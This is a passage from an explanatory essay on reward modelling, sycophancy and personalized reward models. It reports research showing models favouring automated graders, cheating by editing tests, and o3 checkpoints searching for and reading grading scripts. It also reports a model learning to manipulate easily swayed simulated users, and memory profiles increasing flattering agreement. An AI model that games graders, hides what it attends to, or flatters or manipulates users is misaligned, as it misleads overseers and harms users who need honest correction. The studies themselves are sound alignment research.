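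The graders in these experiments were also automated. The documents described a system that scores code, and coding tasks in this kind of reinforcement learning often come with tests that a program can run. A model doesn't need to learn anything about people to learn that passing those tests earns a reward. The results don't show that o3 represented a paid annotator, or that it thought human raters preferred broken promises.

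Training against a grader that is easy to exploit may strengthen the effect. Højmark and colleagues tested two open models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks where the models could cheat by editing the tests. With this training, the average gap in favour of the grader on one coding-style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The 33-point gap in the original gpt-oss-120b suggests that a released model can also lean somewhat towards the grader, at least on a matter of style.

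The evidence that this tendency grows during ordinary training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. For example, both sets of documents reduced broken promises at the early checkpoint, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent. These side effects could distort an individual gap, but they don't explain as well why the same documents produced a much larger gap late in training.

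Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour and didn't read the activations, so their evidence for an internal representation is indirect. The documents changed only the description of who rewards what, and the model's behaviour changed to match. Some of the model's written reasoning mentioned graders, though the researchers picked those examples for illustration. Some checkpoints from the o3 run also searched for the grading scripts and read them, and Anthropic has reported internal signs that one of its models was attending to a grader it never mentioned.

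### Users, raters and graders

Choi and colleagues argue that preference training naturally leads models to represent users, because answers that suit the user get higher rewards. They didn't compare models before and after training to test this. When product users rate answers to their own questions, the user and the rater are the same person, so a model that represents the rater during training also represents the user. Products that store a profile or memory of each user give the model more information about that user than the prompt alone.

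A model can learn the tastes of hired raters without representing the raters themselves. Suppose contractors choose soothing answers whenever a patient sounds frightened. The model then gets a higher reward if it recognizes fear in the prompt and responds with comfort. To do this, it needs to represent the frightened patient but not the contractors, whose taste is reflected only in how the model responds to the fear.

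If raters had taught a model to soothe users it assumes want comfort, steering it away from that assumption would still make it less soothing, as in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. So evidence that an assumption about the user causes flattery doesn't rule out raters as the source of the flattery. To test whether raters contributed, researchers would have to compare how strongly the same assumption affects answers before and after preference training.

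A model could also learn about raters from its pretraining data, which can include papers and news reports on how AI companies hire raters and what those raters tend to prefer. The experiments with invented documents show that models can act on what they have only read about a grader. Højmark and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a model learned from documents what reward models supposedly prefer, and then behaved accordingly. This is close to a belief about raters, because a reward model predicts raters' choices, but the researchers had put it there themselves.

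The same method could test whether models act on beliefs about human raters. One copy of a model would learn from documents that raters reward blunt corrections while users want comfort, and another would learn the reverse. Both would then answer the flu patient. If the first copy corrected the patient more bluntly than the second, the model would be putting its raters' supposed preferences ahead of its users'. If the first copy was gentler, the model would be putting its users' supposed preferences first. If the two copies answered alike, the result would be hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably.

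## Fitting models to individual people

A developer can estimate a separate reward for each person instead of assuming one typical rater. In the business-plan example, where 60% of raters mildly prefer flattery and 40% strongly prefer frankness, giving everyone the frank answer produces an average utility of 4. If each person gets the answer they prefer, the average rises to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10, or 4.6. The developer no longer has to know who cares more, because it doesn't have to weigh one person's preference against another's.

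But people who prefer flattery will still hear that a losing plan is a good one. Fitting a reward to each person can correct the error of averaging different tastes, but it doesn't correct that person's mistaken beliefs and may make the model more likely to agree with them.

### Inferring a person from a few choices

A few clicks are too little data to train a whole reward model for one user. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, therefore trained one reward model for everybody and gave it an extra input, z. This is a list of numbers that stands for whatever sets one person's preferences apart from another's, which is one kind of hidden context. The Bradley–Terry formula becomes

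P(y preferred to y′ | z) = σ(r(x, y, z) − r(x, y′, z))

Nobody tells the program what z means or what kind of person each rater is. A second network, the encoder, reads several of a person's past choices and produces a normal distribution over the values of z that could explain them, written q(z | past choices). Training draws a z from this distribution and uses it to predict another choice by the same person. The loss for that choice is

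−log σ(r(x, chosen, z) − r(x, rejected, z)) + λ · KL(q(z | past choices) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the usual penalty for a bad prediction. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution is from p(z), a standard normal distribution that is the same for everyone. It penalizes the encoder for storing more about a person than the predictions need, and λ sets its strength. For a new user, the encoder computes a z from a few of their choices, without any further training.

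Comparisons don't put different people's rewards on a common scale, which makes it hard to train one policy for all of them. Poddar and colleagues found that it helped to replace an answer's reward with the average chance that a person with that z would prefer the answer to another one, which is a Borda count for one person.

In their language experiments, they simulated users who each cared about a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, and chose answers by GPT-4's scores for that quality. With two kinds of user, a shared reward model based on GPT-2 predicted 49.8% of choices and the personal one predicted 74.8%. The researchers had removed the pairs on which all the users agreed, so a shared model could do little better than guess. They suggest that a real user might answer two to eight survey questions. The method still beat a shared model when they reversed a quarter of a user's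 answers. It did no better than the shared model when they reversed half, because the answers then carried no information.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use a simpler formula:

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of numbers measuring features of the answer, and w_h lists how much person h likes or dislikes each feature. The program learns φ from many raters' choices. For a new person, it keeps φ fixed and fits only the weights w_h, which is logistic regression. In a test on 500 new simulated users, who each liked or disliked 13 measurable traits such as length, ten comparisons per user were enough to predict about 70% of their other choices.

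Barreto and colleagues also learned features without tracking who made each choice, then fitted personal weights to those features. This did no better than a shared model. Developers therefore need to know which choices came from the same rater, but rater identifiers are unreliable in the public datasets.

### From simulated users to real ones

Personal reward models can turn back into shared ones. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the reward model in Poddar and colleagues' method sometimes learns to ignore z, after which the encoder gives everybody the same z. They showed this by reversing all of a person's choices, which should produce a very different z but in these cases left it unchanged. To fix it, they added a term to the loss that pushes the encoder to give mirror-image values of z to each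 person and an imaginary person with the reversed choices. With four kinds of simulated user, this raised accuracy from 57.0% to 61.6%.

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, tested personal reward models on the choices of 131 real people from Chatbot Arena and about 720 from PRISM. They kept only questions where personal taste seemed likely to matter and pairs of responses on which five automated judges disagreed. The table compares variational preference learning with a shared reward model across the three studies.

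| Study and users | Language model | Shared reward: choices predicted | Personal reward: choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues, two simulated kinds | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Poddar and colleagues, four simulated kinds | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 61.5% |
| Kim and Kim, two simulated kinds | Llama 3.2 3B | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| Kim and Kim, four simulated kinds | Llama 3.2 3B | 57.1% | 57.0% |
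| Ryan and colleagues, PRISM | Llama 3.2 3B | 61.7% | 58.3% |
| Ryan and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | Llama 3.2 3B | 69.0% | 56.7% |

The shared model in the last two rows learned from much more data than the personal one, including choices that the researchers had filtered out of the personal model's data, so these rows don't show that personalization hurts. A fairer comparison is between the shared model with and without a written description of each person in its input. On PRISM, adding the description changed accuracy from 64.3% to 63.1% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 63.5% to 64.0% with a 70-billion-parameter one. Both changes are within the margin of error.

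Personalization helped more when a language model acted as the judge without special training. Showing the largest Llama judge examples of a person's earlier choices raised its accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.8% on PRISM. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy grew by about 0.8 points with each additional comparison. The typical user there had made only seven comparisons, so we don't know how well these methods would work for someone who had used a chatbot for years.

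### How far raters differ

Datasets that identify their raters can show whether there is much individual taste to learn. PRISM recruited people from around the world to start five or six conversations each, score the answers from 1 to 100, and write a sentence or two about what they most wanted from a language model.

Ryan and colleagues used those sentences to check descriptions of each person that a language model had inferred from their choices. A second model judged whether each description matched what the person had written. The best descriptions matched their own subject 56.1% of the time and a randomly chosen person 46–47% of the time. People's choices evidently reveal something about them as individuals, but much of what the first model inferred could apply to almost anybody, unless the second model accepted matches too readily.

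Demographic details were a poor substitute for past choices. They raised the accuracy of the smaller Llama judges on PRISM by one to three points and did not improve the accuracy of the largest. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. The variation that matters for learning is in the tastes that would change which answer a model recommends, and a demographically varied panel can have little of it.

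A near-zero average, like the Community Alignment raters' preference for agreement, can hide opposite preferences among individuals. Movva and colleagues found that those raters' reactions to answers about sustainability differed by politics and country.

On some tasks, people differ less than advocates of personalization suggest. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines the five most active raters in a dataset of Reddit post summaries. At least one of the five dissented on 49% of the pairs, but each rater sided with the majority 81–87% of the time. Most of the personalization methods tested performed about as well as a shared model on this dataset. A personal model can predict someone's choices more accurately than a shared model does, but only up to the rate at which that person would repeat those choices. The dataset has no repeated judgments, so it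 can't be used to measure that rate.

Individual habits can also be stable but hard to detect from a few judgments. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026), four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another and explained why. A classifier identified the annotator 57% of the time from a single judgment and 96% of the time from the average of 50. The explanations gave the classifier far more information than a click would, so a chatbot would probably be hard to personalize from a handful of comparisons.

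### People unlike any rater

A personal model for a new user still depends on the raters who trained it. Barreto and colleagues derived a bound on how much worse a reward model could do on people in general than on its training data. The bound shrinks towards zero as the number of raters grows, but with a fixed number of raters it levels off, however many comparisons each makes. By this bound, the best use of a fixed budget is to collect one comparison from each of as many raters as possible. Variational preference learning can't use data like that, because its encoder needs several choices by the same person.

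More comparisons from the new user may not help either. If all the raters who liked warm answers also liked agreeable ones, the program might learn a single feature for both. Then no set of weights could describe the preferences of a flu patient who wants a warm reply that corrects her.

Dong and colleagues tested eight methods, partly on a dataset in which eight reward models simulated the users. One simulated user agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. A reward model shared by all users failed to capture this user's preferences, while one trained only on this user's choices captured them. The method with the best average accuracy learns from everyone's choices and keeps track of who made them. It captured this user's preferences only partly, which a developer who looked only at the average would miss.

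For new users, one method used 30 to 300 comparisons to come close to the accuracy of fully trained personal models. It was trained beforehand to predict a user's choices from a small set of examples. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user was only marginally better than using the shared model.

Fitting a reward model to individual users also sometimes lowered its scores on tests of safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues took a model that already did well on these tests and trained it further on one user's preferences at a time. Its scores hardly changed after training on the Reddit summaries, but they fell by as much as 20% after training on the two artificial datasets, where users disagreed more. These scores are for reward models, so they don't measure how much a chatbot's own safety would decline.

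### What a profile does to the answer

Shapira and colleagues' formula implies that personal rewards could increase flattery. In the earlier invented example, patients who trust antibiotics choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, while independent raters, a fifth of whom share that trust, choose it 40% of the time. Suppose a policy starts out agreeing with one such patient 40% of the time. At β = 4, a shared reward fitted to the raters' choices lowers that to 12%, while a reward fitted to the patient's own choices raises it to 99%. The shared reward misrepresents her preference, but it makes the policy less likely to agree with her mistaken belief.

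Products can also personalize answers without a personal reward, by placing a description of the user or a record of past conversations before the question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how this affects inappropriate agreement, using 14 models and 3,298 prompts. They wrote each prompt to elicit agreement with a particular invented person. The table shows how the rate of inappropriate agreement changed compared with the same prompts on their own. The long texts each contained about 32,000 tokens.

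| Placed before the question | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the same person | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a conversation with that person | +3.53 |
| The profile, then long technical text | +2.42 |
| Conversation with an invented person, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Profile of a different person | little change |
| Long technical text alone | −1.45 |

The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Questions and answers about science, mathematics and coding slightly reduced agreement, so length can't explain the effect. Knowing the user can't fully explain it either, because a conversation with somebody else also increased agreement. Perhaps any personal talk makes a sociable reply seem more fitting.

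The people and their profiles were synthetic, and the prompts were meant to be tempting, so the 6.97 points aren't an estimate of how much a memory feature changes ordinary conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real histories. Over two weeks, 38 students at US colleges asked the researchers' chatbot their everyday questions, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without a student's history or a memory profile drawn from it. A language model judged whether each answer acknowledged any wrongdoing by the person asking.

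Memory profiles produced the largest increases in agreement for three models, at 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. With Llama 4 Scout, the full conversations increased agreement by 25%, but the profiles had no significant effect. Neither had a significant effect on GPT-5.1. The two studies measure agreement differently, so their figures aren't comparable. In both, though, a short profile could increase agreement more than a long conversation, and some models barely changed, so memory doesn't have to make a model flatter its user.

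Jain and colleagues also had models explain political topics, and the students rated how well each explanation reflected their own views. When a model had the history, its explanations mirrored a student's views more closely only if it could infer those views correctly. GPT-4.1 Mini's inferences were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of the students and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%.

Models can adapt to a user's resistance even without a profile, so the people who most need correction may be the least likely to get it. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' baseline, the model agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of the time when the user seemed open to it.

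Training can make such differences much worse. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easily swayed. The models learned to manipulate those users while treating the others normally. A test that averaged over all the users could easily have missed the manipulation. Although this early demonstration used simulated users, it shows that a model can learn which users to flatter as well as how much to flatter them.

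### Tastes and mistaken beliefs

Cai and Li argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions. That is plausible when someone asks for a birthday poem, but people often ask a question because they don't know the answer. Cai and Li's method estimates how carefully a user chooses, but a careful user can still choose a wrong answer.

Suppose the flu patient values warmth at 1 and accuracy at 2, and doesn't care whether an answer agrees with her. Because she believes antibiotics work, she thinks the letter requesting them is accurate and any correction is inaccurate. The table shows how she values three answers now and how she would value them if she knew the facts.

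| Answer | Value to her now | Value if informed |
|---|---|---|
| Warm letter requesting antibiotics | 3 | 1 |
| Curt correction | 0 | 2 |
| Warm correction | 1 | 3 |

Her taste for warmth is the same in both columns. A personal reward model learns the values in the first column, and more data on her choices would only make those estimates more precise. If its features are warmth, agreement and true accuracy, it will weight agreement 2 points higher than accuracy, although she values accuracy 2 points more.

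Barreto and colleagues suggest adding handmade features to a reward to cover agreed standards such as safety and factuality. A developer might then fix the weight on accuracy at 2 for everyone and fit only the other weights to each person. That alone would fail in this example, because the patient's choices reveal only the difference between her weights on agreement and accuracy. The program would raise her weight on agreement to 4 and still rank the letter first. The developer would also have to remove agreement from the personal part of the reward. The warm correction would then come first, and the patient would keep the tone she likes.

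This requires a reliable measure of accuracy, which exists for antibiotics but not for most quarrels between friends. Lang and Forré's method comes closer to separating taste from belief because it interprets approval in light of what the rater believed. To use it, the developer would have to know that the patient thought the letter was accurate, and someone would have to ask her because past choices don't contain that information.

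A developer could also ask people to choose, show them the relevant evidence and ask them to choose again. If the patient switched to the warm correction, her first choice had depended on her belief about antibiotics. If she understood the evidence and still wanted the letter, the developer would have learned something about her taste. None of the personal reward models described here includes this step. It would be too slow to use for every comparison, but a small sample could show how often a model is fitted to choices that depend on mistaken beliefs.
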